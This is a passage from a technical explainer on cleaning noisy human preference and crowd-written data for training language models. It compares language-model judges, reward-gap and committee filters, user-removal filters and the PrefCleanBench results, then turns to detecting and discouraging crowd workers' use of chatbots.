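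The bias also depends on which text the developer chooses. "Police" and "bark" might be linked in local newspapers, through reports of noise complaints, but perhaps not in dog-training manuals. For six cities, Gordon compared the population with how often English web text mentions people living there, and found that cities in non-English-speaking countries had the fewest mentions for their size. A worker whose answer reflects life in such a place may be less likely to pass a filter built on English text.

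Defenders of association filters can reply that the score only has to detect irrelevance, not measure truth or approval, since other checks can deal with bad advice. The way people write may even be the right standard for detecting irrelevance. Gordon accepts that text is a better guide than the world for some tasks, such as working out the grammar of a sentence, where it matters how often people write that cats meow rather than how often cats meow.

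This reply works much better for high scores than for low ones. A relevance filter is right to keep the chocolate answer, which is relevant, but it removes "Call the police", which is relevant too. The published tests loosely fit this pattern. Feldman's method had some success when the bad entries were random mismatches, whereas about two thirds of the entries that Shudo's filters rejected were good. However, the two studies used different methods and languages, and Shudo's annotators judged common sense, not relevance.

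A strong association is therefore a better reason to keep a response than a weak association is to remove one. For the six invented responses, letting a strong association override the word-overlap filter's minimum threshold, but not its maximum, would keep the earplugs response and raise precision from two in four to two in three. Recall would stay at two in three because the chatbot text passes both checks. A person reviewing the responses with low scores on both measures would have only "good nice good" and "Call the police" to judge.

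## Filters that use a language model or reward model as judge

"Good nice good" and "Call the police" both score badly on word overlap and word association, though only "Call the police" answers the question about the barking dog. A language model can process the question and response together, which may be enough to tell the two apart. Developers use models as judges in four main ways: they use a language model to score each text, use a reward model to look for labels that don't fit the rest of its training data, have several existing reward models vote on a label, or use a model to identify people whose labels it often contradicts. Most tests of these filters involve labels on model-written text.

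### A language model scores the text

The developer writes a prompt containing the criteria, the question and the text to judge. The model returns a score or a verdict, and the filter acts on it. *RLAR* (2026), which describes a reward system for training language models, includes a prompt with instructions to fail a sample if the user's request or the reply is below standard, and to give a brief reason. Faults in a reply include factual errors, missing content, incoherent writing and misreading of the request. *RLAR* applies this to model-written replies, but the method needs no second text for comparison, so it also works on a single crowd-written response.

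The filter's results depend heavily on the judge's criteria. A model that checks only whether a response answers the question should fail "good nice good" and pass "Call the police". If it also checks for missing content, it may fail "Call the police" because the response is only three words long. Advice that a worker pasted from a chatbot would probably pass both checks.

The model can score both texts in a pair, and the filter treats the human label as wrong if the text the human rejected scores higher. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) prompted a model to score texts from 1 to 10 using criteria that included depth, creativity and level of detail. Those criteria would count against a short answer such as "Wear earplugs" in almost any comparison.

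Judges of this kind often disagree with people. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) compared a Gemini model's choices with 155,577 human preference labels on chatbot replies, excluding ties, and found that they matched 68% of the time. A filter that removed every label the model disagreed with would therefore discard about 32% of the dataset, but the match rate doesn't show how many of those labels were mistakes.

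Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to filter messages in which users complained about a chatbot's reply or corrected it. Gemini 3 Flash classified each message by whether it contained advice that should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and kept 47.9% of them. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these classifications and marked 86.1% as correct and 7.3% as incorrect. The annotator didn't know enough about the subject to judge the rest. The annotator saw the model's reasoning, which may have made its classifications more convincing. The 86.1% combines kept and removed messages, so it measures neither precision nor recall.

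That filter removed personal preferences on purpose. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Removing this message makes sense if the aim is to improve the recipe for everyone, but in a dataset of people's values, the same rule would remove much of what the developer wanted to collect.

### Reward models look for labels that don't fit

The reward-gap filter starts by training several reward models on the dataset it is meant to clean. For each pair, it calculates

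gap = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

and averages the result over the models. A negative gap means that the models prefer the text the person rejected, even though they saw that person's label in training. This can happen because the models learn patterns from the whole dataset and may not memorise every exception. The gap therefore measures how well a label fits with the others, and a sincere minority preference can look just like a mistake.

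Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the preference dataset from Bai's team, giving each the data in a different order. In about 25% of the pairs, the reply the worker preferred got a lower average score from the models than the one the worker rejected. In one of these pairs, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the worker preferred a reply that called this a tough question to one that listed study methods. The preferred reply scored 5.86 lower on average. In another pair, the average scores were almost equal because both replies asked the user what kind of running programme they wanted.

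The team also sorted a separate validation set into groups of 500 pairs by their gap and had GPT-4 label the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 16.4% of the pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% in a group near zero and 95.6% in the highest group. The team then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data. The two tenths with the lowest gaps produced models that did worse than guessing on the validation set, and the next two produced models that were right about half the time. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths made them useful for training. But GPT-4 had cleaned the validation set, so these results partly measure agreement with GPT-4.

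Wang and Zheng's team also tried keeping doubtful labels and reducing their influence. Label smoothing trains the reward model as if each label had a small chance α of being wrong. If p is the probability that the model gives to the human choice, the loss is

loss = −(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p is 1 − α. With α at 0.1, the best gap between the two scores is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, even if every label favours the same text. Ordinary training would keep widening the gap. A follow-up by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, uses score differences to adjust training automatically, which makes use of the whole dataset. *CleanRM* (2026) argues that most noise-correction methods wrongly assume the same error rate for every pair, and proposes correcting for errors with the help of a few clean labels.

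### A committee votes

A developer can also use reward models that other people have trained, as Yeh and colleagues did in their study of unreliable labels. Each model scores both texts in a pair, and it disagrees with the human label if it gives the rejected text the higher score. The filter acts on the pair if a majority of the models disagree with the label, or only if all of them do. Models trained elsewhere are less likely to have learned the mistakes in the dataset being filtered.

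As with human reviewers, voting helps most when the models make different mistakes. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, and each of six models independently picks the better text 70% of the time. The table compares three rules for removing a label.

| Rule | Correct labels removed | Wrong labels removed (recall) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model votes against it | 30% | 70% | 37% |
| At least four of six vote against it | 7% | 74% | 73% |
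| All six vote against it | 0.07% | 12% | 98% |

Real committees probably gain less than this, because developers often train reward models on overlapping data. The models may also have learned the same majority taste on questions of opinion, so a unanimous vote against an unusual preference would be much weaker evidence than it appears.

Both the reward gap and the committee vote need pairs in which a person has chosen one response over the other. They could clean OpenAssistant's rankings, but not responses that nobody has compared. A reward model can score a single response, but the score has no natural zero. A developer could remove the lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, but that would be a different filter from the ones in these studies. It would probably also remove unpopular opinions.

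### Removing people who often contradict a model

One odd label is weak evidence against a person, but ten are stronger. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, developed a filter based on this idea. It has four steps:

1. Split the labelled data into several parts.
2. Train a model on all but one part, have it predict the labels in the part left out, and repeat this for every part.
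3. Calculate how often each person's labels contradict the predictions.
4. Remove everything from anyone whose share of contradictions exceeds a threshold.

A second version also removes contradicted labels from the people who remain. A third gives each label a combined score:

score = α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the person's other labels

Here, trust is the probability that the model assigns to the label the person gave, and α is a weight that the developer chooses.

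Ju's team tested the filters on crowd workers' messages, each labelled safe or unsafe. The team simulated the bad users. "Trolls" supplied half of the data and gave the wrong label 80% of the time. "Gaslight trolls" supplied only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, and labelled them safe. Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user. The table gives the classifier's error rate after training on the filtered data.

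| Filter | Error with trolls | Precision and recall with trolls | Error with gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | 21% |
| Remove contradicted labels | 19% | 57%, 68% | 31% |
| Remove users | 23% | 67%, 69% | 38% |
| Remove users, then labels | 12% | 54%, 83% | 28% |
| Combined score | 15% | 52%, 95% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 8% | 100%, 100% | 5% |

Removing users and then individual labels worked best against ordinary trolls, but almost half of what it removed was not troll data. Removing examples at random would have had a precision of 40% or 50%, depending on whether a troll's correctly labelled messages count as bad. The filter still reduced the error because it caught most of the troll data.

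All four filters made the classifier worse when the data contained messages from gaslight trolls. Checking labels one at a time caught only 12% of these messages, probably because the model could not recognise the abuse either. Removing users caught 63% and removed nobody else's messages, but the classifier's error still rose from 21% to 38%. So even a filter with good precision and recall can make a dataset worse for training.

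Ju and colleagues then studied messages that the public had written to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta. Crowd workers judged whether 527 of these messages were good replies. The users had not labelled their own messages, so the team treated every message as if its writer had marked it safe. They report that user-based methods again improved troll detection. Developers could treat crowd workers' responses the same way, counting each submission as a claim that the text is good.

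Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used the filter to build BlenderBot 3x. They had 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to the chatbot's messages. Removing users who often contradicted the model raised the accuracy of their reward model from 80.7% to 82.0%. The team set aside 8% of its 22,928 crowd-worker labels for testing and counted only messages on which all three workers agreed. The test therefore had at most about 1,800 messages, so the filtering led the reward model to classify at most 24 more of them correctly.

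Training instead on the crowd workers' labels, which were only about a quarter as numerous, gave 88.8% accuracy. Adding the filtered reactions raised this to 89.2%. Using these better labels improved accuracy much more than filtering the reactions did, but the test is biased towards them because crowd workers also made its reference judgements.

There is better evidence that disagreement with a model can identify unreliable people. Wang, Lauriola and Moschitti (2023), in *Accurate Training of Web-based Question Answering Systems with Feedback from Ranked Users*, studied 16 million reactions to answers that a virtual assistant took from web pages. They ranked users by how well their reactions matched the scores of a model trained on other data. Experts then checked samples, and their judgements correlated at 0.73 with reactions from the top tenth of the ranking, 0.49 with a random sample and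 0.36 with the bottom tenth. A model trained on the top tenth ranked a correct answer first for 81.3% of test questions, compared with 78.2% for a random tenth and 80.4% for the full dataset. The comparison with a random tenth separates the effect of choosing better users from the effect of using less data.

Most of those answers could be judged right or wrong. In a dataset of opinions, a person with consistent but unusual views would contradict the model as often as a troll does, and the filter would remove everything they wrote. *SLVMEval* (2026), in which crowd workers compared videos, used a more cautious procedure. It flagged workers for extreme speed, for persistent disagreement on cases where the others nearly all agreed, and for very low accuracy on easy tasks. A person reviewed anyone who showed several of these signs before excluding them. The project excluded 227 workers this way.

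The table summarises what each of the four filters needs.

| Filter | What it needs | Can it judge crowd-written responses? |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model score | Written criteria | Yes, one at a time |
| Reward gap | Many pairs with human choices | Only after people have compared them |
| Committee vote | Pairs with human choices, and existing reward models | Only after people have compared them |
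| User removal | Several labels from each person, and a model to check them | Yes, if each submission counts as a label of "good" |

### PrefCleanBench

Yeh and Li compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They used four datasets, which range from 8,677 to 160,800 training pairs:

- Anthropic-HH, the dataset from Bai's team, has crowd workers' labels.
- UltraFeedback has labels from GPT-4.
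- PKU-SafeRLHF has labels from people working with a model.
- HelpSteer2 has crowd workers' labels, and people wrote some of its texts.

The results are therefore almost entirely about labels on model-written text.

For each cleaned dataset, Yeh and Li first trained Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, to imitate the chosen texts. They then tuned it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains no separate reward model. Its loss is

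loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ] )

where π is the probability that the model being tuned gives to a text, π₀ is the probability it gave before tuning, and β is a constant. This is the pairwise loss with the reward model's score replaced by how much more probable the text has become. A wrong label therefore acts on the language model directly.

The cleaning methods use reward gaps, a committee of six public reward models, GPT-4o as a judge, or rules about the prompts and texts. Two methods use tags that describe what a prompt asks for, and keep only the 6,000 prompts with the most tags or the most varied tags. The others remove doubtful pairs or flip their labels. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the tuned model's replies.

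| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
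| Majority vote, remove | **7.29** | **4.25** | **8.48** | **6.83** |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Most tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Most varied tags | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Instruction-following difficulty, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difficulty gap, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Difficulty gap, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Removal after a majority vote scored highest on all four datasets, though its lead on UltraFeedback was small. Removal by the GPT-4o judge raised the score slightly on three datasets but lowered it on HelpSteer2.

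Yeh and Li argue that removal generally works better than flipping because many flagged pairs have no good label. They read 50 flagged and 50 retained pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to write product descriptions without any product data. Flipping the labels doesn't fix these pairs, and it makes correct labels wrong. But when all six models opposed a label in Anthropic-HH, flipping scored 6.84 and removal 6.28. This fits the earlier finding that most of the clearest disagreements in this dataset were human mistakes, and it partly reconciles PrefCleanBench's results with the success of flipping in *Secrets of RLHF*.

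The paper's explanation for why the committee beat the single judge is less convincing. According to the paper, when both replies are harmful, GPT-4o in effect chooses at random and keeps the pair half the time, while the committee's mixed votes make removal more likely. But if six judges voted independently and at random, at least four would oppose the human label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge. The explanation works only if the committee tends to oppose the human label on such pairs.

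Removal by instruction-following difficulty left every dataset worse than no cleaning. This method removes texts with a negative association with the prompt, but it also removes the most strongly associated texts, which an association filter would keep. Its results are therefore not evidence against the association filters in the previous section. Two other reward models, however, scored the method above no cleaning on PKU-SafeRLHF, so its failure on that dataset is doubtful.

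### How far to trust the benchmark

The same version of GPT-4o both cleaned data and served as an evaluator, with the same prompt for both tasks. As evaluator, it compared replies to 200 test prompts from models tuned on cleaned and uncleaned data. This could favour data that GPT-4o had cleaned, because a model tuned on that data would have learned to give replies that GPT-4o rates highly. There is little sign of this bias, because when GPT-4o cleaned the data by removal, the resulting model won or tied only 49% of comparisons on Anthropic-HH and 47% on HelpSteer2.

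The separate reward model helps with this problem because it took no part in the cleaning. However, it is the same kind of model as the committee's members and may share their preferences, which could favour the committee's filters. GPT-4o's comparisons provide another check. After majority-vote removal, the cleaned model won or tied 65% to 77% of them, depending on the dataset. The two measures therefore agree on the main result, although counting ties as successes raises the GPT-4o figures. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping after a majority vote also had a 55% win-or-tie rate, even though it halved the average reward.

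Yeh and Li repeated the reward measurement with two more reward models. Majority-vote removal came first in six of the eight comparisons. On UltraFeedback, one of these models rated leaving the data uncleaned above all 13 cleaning methods. That model is a smaller relative of one of the committee's members, so it is not a fully independent judge.

The benchmark also tests majority-vote removal with seven other preference-tuning methods and four other language models. Across the seven methods, removal raised the average reward in 26 of 28 cases, but in one of the two exceptions, on HelpSteer2, the reward fell sharply, from 6.92 to 4.31. Across the four models, it raised the reward in 11 of 16 cases, and all five failures were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. It raised the reward on Anthropic-HH in every setting.

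*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as having minimal noise of their own, and flips labels to test its method. Low noise would explain why cleaning UltraFeedback helped so little. But majority-vote removal produced its largest gain on PKU-SafeRLHF, which low noise would not explain unless the gain came from removing poor texts rather than wrong labels.

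Another result on PKU-SafeRLHF is difficult to explain. The majority rule removes every pair that the unanimous rule removes, plus others. Yet filtering with the unanimous rule lowered the reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while filtering with the majority rule raised it to 8.48. The same pattern appeared with two other reward models, so it is probably not a measurement error. Yeh and Li report no repeated training runs, so one run could have gone badly by chance.

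Removing pairs also changes the length of training and the mix of prompts, not just the quality of the labels. Each model went through its data once, in batches of 64 pairs, so it trained for about 2,500 steps on the full Anthropic-HH dataset but only about 94 on 6,000 pairs. The tag methods ignore the labels, yet they still beat no cleaning on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF. Some of the gains from other filters may therefore come from shorter training or better prompts. PrefCleanBench has no method that removes the same number of pairs at random, which would help separate these effects.

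Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data by reward gap and by difficulty gap, and concluded that removing between 20% and 30% is best. The average rewards don't show a consistent optimum. Removing 10% by difficulty gap was best on three of the four datasets, and on UltraFeedback, removing data by reward gap did not beat using the full dataset at any of the four shares. The main results also use the best of the four shares, which biases them in favor of these two methods.

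Low cost is a clear advantage. Cleaning Anthropic-HH with GPT-4o cost about $350, or a fifth of a cent per pair. The committee took less than six hours on four Nvidia H200 processors. The judge was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a newer model might do better.

### Corrections that judges overlook

A stronger judge can still fail to recognise the value of a text. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by planting errors in model-written answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. One planted error deleted the condition from a database command, so the command erased every user account instead of only the inactive ones. A second model then revised each answer twice, once with simulated user feedback that explained the fix and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged which revision was better.

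The larger of two revising models fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. Yet the judge preferred the revision made without feedback in 37.8% of comparisons and the one made with feedback in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. That preference could be reasonable when both revisions fixed the error. But in the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback fixed it, the judge chose that revision just 54.6% of the time. For the smaller model, whose uncorrected errors were probably easier to notice, the judge chose the revision with feedback in 80.9% of such cases.

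The team suspects that models are worse at judging problems they can't solve, and tested this by having the larger revising model judge the smaller one's work. The larger model chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the error without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. The difference supports the hypothesis, but the paper's title overstates the result, because the judge was still usually right about errors it had needed feedback to fix.

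The study also used 1,000 real examples of user feedback. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These figures are less reliable than those for the planted errors, because another language model labeled which revisions had fixed the problem, and its agreement with a human annotator was low (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors).

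A filter based on such a judge could remove the human contributions that would add the most new knowledge to the model. Developers may be able to reduce this risk by changing what they ask the judge. When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. It did much worse when the two texts also differed in style and content. For crowd-written responses, asking about one specific fault is therefore likely to be safer than asking which text is better overall.

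## Responses that workers produced with a chatbot

The sixth invented answer about the barking dog, "A calm talk with your neighbour may resolve the barking", came from a chatbot. It is fluent and relevant, so it passes the word-overlap and association filters, and a language model acting as judge would probably pass it too. The same sentence would be a good response from a worker who believed it, but the developer asked what the worker thought, and this worker submitted a chatbot's answer instead. The text alone contains little evidence of this, so developers have to look at how the worker entered it, how closely it resembles other workers' answers, and whether the worker admits to using a chatbot.

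### What a reward model learns from pasted text

Suppose that of 100 workers asked what they would do about a noisy neighbour, 40 would talk to the neighbour, 40 would wear earplugs and 20 would call the police. If 30% of each group paste a chatbot's answer, and the chatbot always recommends talking calmly, the dataset will contain 58 answers in favour of talking, 28 for earplugs and 14 for the police. This is a systematic error, so collecting more responses in the same way would not remove it.

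Pasted chatbot text also changes the comparisons that a reward model learns from. If the developer pairs the 100 responses at random, only about 49% of the pairs will contain two answers that people wrote themselves. About 42% will contain one chatbot response, and the other 9% will contain two. For those pairs, the label records a choice between two versions of the same advice.

People may well prefer the chatbot's text in the mixed pairs. For *When AI Gives Advice* (2026), Kumar, Zhang and colleagues recruited people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, to rank replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline without being told who had written them. The judges ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the highest-voted Reddit comments, even though they more readily identified the models' replies as AI-written.

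Such labels accurately record what the judges preferred. But a reward model trained on them could learn to give higher scores to hedged wording such as "may resolve", and a language model trained on those scores would learn to write like the chatbot the workers used. The studies that measure how often workers use chatbots did not train reward models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### How common it is

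The first estimate, from June 2023, is in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words, a task they chose because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. Their detector classed 21 of 46 summaries (46%) as machine-written at a 50% probability threshold, and 15 (33%) at a 98% threshold. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval for the 46% figure runs from 31% to 61%.

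In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task a month later on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. They estimated that between 33% and 35% of 168 workers had used a language model.

Open survey questions are closer to the question about the dog. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of Prolific participants reported using language models to help answer such questions. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) adds that the study had about 800 participants and that the researchers promised not to bar anyone from future studies for admitting to using these tools. About a quarter said they used them sometimes, and fewer than 10% very often. Because the 34% is a share of people, most of whom used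 the tools only sometimes, the share of responses is probably much lower.

Chatbot use was more common among men, Black participants, Republicans, college graduates and newcomers to the platform. Even a perfect detector would therefore remove a larger share of opinions from some groups than from others.

### The signs that researchers use

Between August 2025 and March 2026, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had seen responses that they believed came from language models. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, either because they were better at noticing such text or because they had run more studies. Both figures may be too high, since researchers who had met the problem were probably more likely to take part.

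Only five of the 44 used detection software. The table lists the more common signs of chatbot use and, for each, a way an honest worker could show it.

| Sign | Researchers who used it, of 44 | How an honest worker can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-like style | 28 | They write formally, or have picked up phrases from chatbots |
| Very fast completion | 28 | They have a short answer, or have done similar tasks before |
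| Overly fluent or generic text | 19 | They used a grammar checker, or hold a common view |
| Similarity between workers | 14 | They agree with each other |
| Formatting marks, such as asterisks around a heading | 14 | They drafted the answer in a program that uses such marks |

Writing style may become a weaker sign of chatbot use over time. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that people's speech has changed since ChatGPT appeared, and they expect some people to avoid phrases that sound like a chatbot. Clumsy writing can also mislead researchers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, one investigation found that apparent bots were really people in other countries who spoke little English and answered surveys for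 money. Their answers may still have been worthless.

Of the 44 researchers, 25 (56.8%) excluded the suspect responses. Twelve kept them with a warning label, 11 set them aside for separate analysis, and six kept them without special treatment. Some did more than one of these. Seventeen rejected workers' submissions and 17 blocked workers, mostly because of signs like those in the table.

### Detectors and typing records

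A detector is a classifier trained on texts written by people and texts written by models. For the first study of summaries, Veselovsky and colleagues took the human texts from a 2019 project that used the same task, before ChatGPT existed. They had ChatGPT write summaries from the same instructions, then fine-tuned a small language model to estimate the probability that a text was machine-written. It classified about 99% of new summaries correctly, and 97% when its training data included no summaries of the same abstract. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

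Most projects could not copy this method because they have no answers to their question from before chatbots were common. The accuracy may also be lower outside the test. When the larger team ran its own detector and GPTZero on 720 further summaries, the two disagreed on 14.5% of them, so their error rates on those summaries must add up to at least 14.5%. GPTZero may have made most of the errors, though.

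Rewording weakens the patterns that a detector has learned. Velutharambath and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that detectors are substantially less accurate on paraphrased text and on kinds of text that were not in their training data. Text with mixed authorship is even harder to classify, since detectors usually learn from texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. If a worker typed "talk calm to neighbour maybe barking stop" and asked a chatbot to correct the English, the result could match the sixth response word for word. A detector that flagged it would correctly identify the chatbot's wording, even though the opinion was the worker's.

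A script in the web page can log keystrokes, pasting and time, which are evidence that doesn't depend on the response's wording. Veselovsky and colleagues flagged anyone who finished in less time than it takes to read at 400 words a minute and type at 80. For a 400-word abstract and a 100-word summary, that limit is 2 minutes 15 seconds. They also looked for four blank lines that ChatGPT's website added when people copied text in a certain way. These rules should rarely flag an honest worker, but they miss anyone who takes their time and copies the text differently.

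Pasting alone is weak evidence that a worker used a chatbot. In the Mechanical Turk study, 41 of the 46 summaries involved pasting, but the detector at its stricter setting classed 26 of those 41 as human. Many workers had pasted phrases from the abstract. Records of pasting are more useful when combined with a detector. On Prolific, the detector had no access to the typing records, yet it flagged 55% of summaries by workers who had copied text and 9% of the others. A worker who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and types it in leaves no record of pasting.

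### Automated respondents and false accusations

Some software can complete a whole survey without a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and people who are not reading. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human.

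His experiment shows that such software is possible, but it doesn't measure how often people use it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey's checks is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that tracks its users' identities, devices and behaviour. They add that researchers should not confuse automated respondents with people who get help from a chatbot. One of the group works for Prolific and another has advised it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their letter. Their distinction still matters for filtering, because an assisted worker may have an opinion worth keeping and an automated respondent has none.

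Prolific also funded a study that, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check Prolific's detector. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. With only 124 human surveys, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, so even the few responses flagged at the 12 companies could be false alarms. The study's lead researcher thinks the flagged responses came mainly from older scripted bots, because the responses were of poor quality, while the chatbots he tested did better than people on nearly every measure.

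To calculate the share of accusations that are false, let b be the share of responses that are machine-made, s the share of those that the test flags, and f the share of honest responses that it flags. Then

share of accusations that are false = (1 − b)f / ( bs + (1 − b)f )

The developer doesn't know b, but can estimate it from q, the share of all responses that the test flags:

b = (q − f) / (s − f)

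Veselovsky and colleagues used a correction of this kind, which changed their estimate for Prolific from 33.3% to 35.4%.

The most useful figures for this calculation come from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), in which Zhang, Walatka and colleagues gave the same survey to 211 people in person. They flagged any respondent who failed at least one of five tests, which covered typing patterns, questions too hard for most people, instructions that only software could see, and a standard bot check. They flagged 2.4% of the people and every commercial AI agent that had simple instructions, so f is 0.024 and s is 1. The table applies the formulas to their results for seven platforms.

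| Platform | Flagged | Estimated share of agents | Estimated share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 6.0% | 4% | 39% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 6% | 26% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 9% | 20% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 10% | 18% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 12% | 15% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% | 18% | 10% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% | 40% | 4% |

About two in five of the people flagged by the same tests on Prolific would be honest, compared with only about one in 25 on Mechanical Turk. These estimates are rough, because the false-alarm rate comes from five people and each platform supplied between 76 and 205 responses. The share of people flagged on Prolific was not significantly different from the share flagged in person, so all 12 people flagged on Prolific could have been honest. Research assistants ran the in-person sessions, whereas people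 at home can look up answers or paste text. If honest people fail more often at home, the true share of flagged people who are honest is higher on each platform than the table shows.

Zhang and colleagues say that their tests may miss people who use a language model to improve their own answers. Readers therefore cannot use the table to estimate how many workers would submit a response like the sixth.

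### Discouraging chatbot use

Preventing workers from using a chatbot avoids the need to accuse anyone of it. In a second experiment on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the summary task. The table gives their detector's estimate of language model use in each version.

| Instruction | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
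|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use AI, and that the team would monitor it | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The strictest versions reduced chatbot use by a little over 40%, but they had side effects. Among summaries the detector classed as human, those by workers told not to use AI contained fewer of the abstract's key terms. Disabling pasting also removes one of the best signs that a worker is still using a chatbot. Showing the text as an image is probably less effective now that chatbots can read images.

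Thirty-one of the researchers who had seen machine-written responses had taken precautions beforehand. About two thirds of them used warnings, and 61% used attention checks, though Westwood's software almost always passed such checks. Rilla and colleagues suggest spoken answers or live video sessions. Both are harder to automate but raise privacy concerns, and live sessions also take much more of the researchers' time. Clearer questions may be an easier remedy, since Zulkey reports that many participants who used AI said they did so when the instructions were unclear to them.

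### When the worker agrees with the chatbot

Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all use of language models as cheating, and ask whether text written with the help of a spellchecker would count as synthetic. In the 2025 survey, the most common reason participants gave for using a chatbot was that they needed help expressing their thoughts. Rejecting all assisted text would probably most affect people writing in a second language. Of 120 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues when such help was acceptable, 22 mentioned editing or correcting grammar. Kumar and colleagues found that a model's edits reliably improved human advice, and that judges were less likely to mistake advice for AI writing if a person had written the first draft.

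The argument against assisted text is that people can agree with an answer they would never have given. A worker might read the advice about a calm talk and sincerely agree with it, but would have said "Wear earplugs" if they had answered first. Janet Xu, who worked on the 2025 survey, is less worried about people who use a chatbot to sharpen their own opinion than about those who borrow its account of what others think. Velutharambath's team also cites research that found that even light edits can change the meaning of a person's text. Fourteen of the 120 researchers said that crowd workers should never use language models, and some argued that if a model's output were good enough, there would be no reason to hire a crowd.

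How to treat these responses depends on what the developer wants from them. In the Prolific experiment, summaries that the detector attributed to models contained 40% of the key terms, compared with 31% for the others, but they were much more alike. For demonstrations, the gain in quality may be worth the loss of variety, and a competent worker's approval is much of what the developer is paying for. For a dataset of opinions, a pasted response that the worker only agrees with is better treated as a label on model-written text. It is evidence that one person found the advice acceptable, but not that they would have suggested it.

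Developers can only make that distinction if they know where the text came from, and workers often don't say. In the same experiment, typing records or impossible speed showed that 31 workers had used AI, but only 11 of them admitted it, even though the team had promised that they would still be paid. Developers could ask workers for a few words of their own before offering help with the wording, and keep both versions. Workers could still ask a chatbot for those few words, but it would save them little effort.

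## Testing a filter when there is no correct answer

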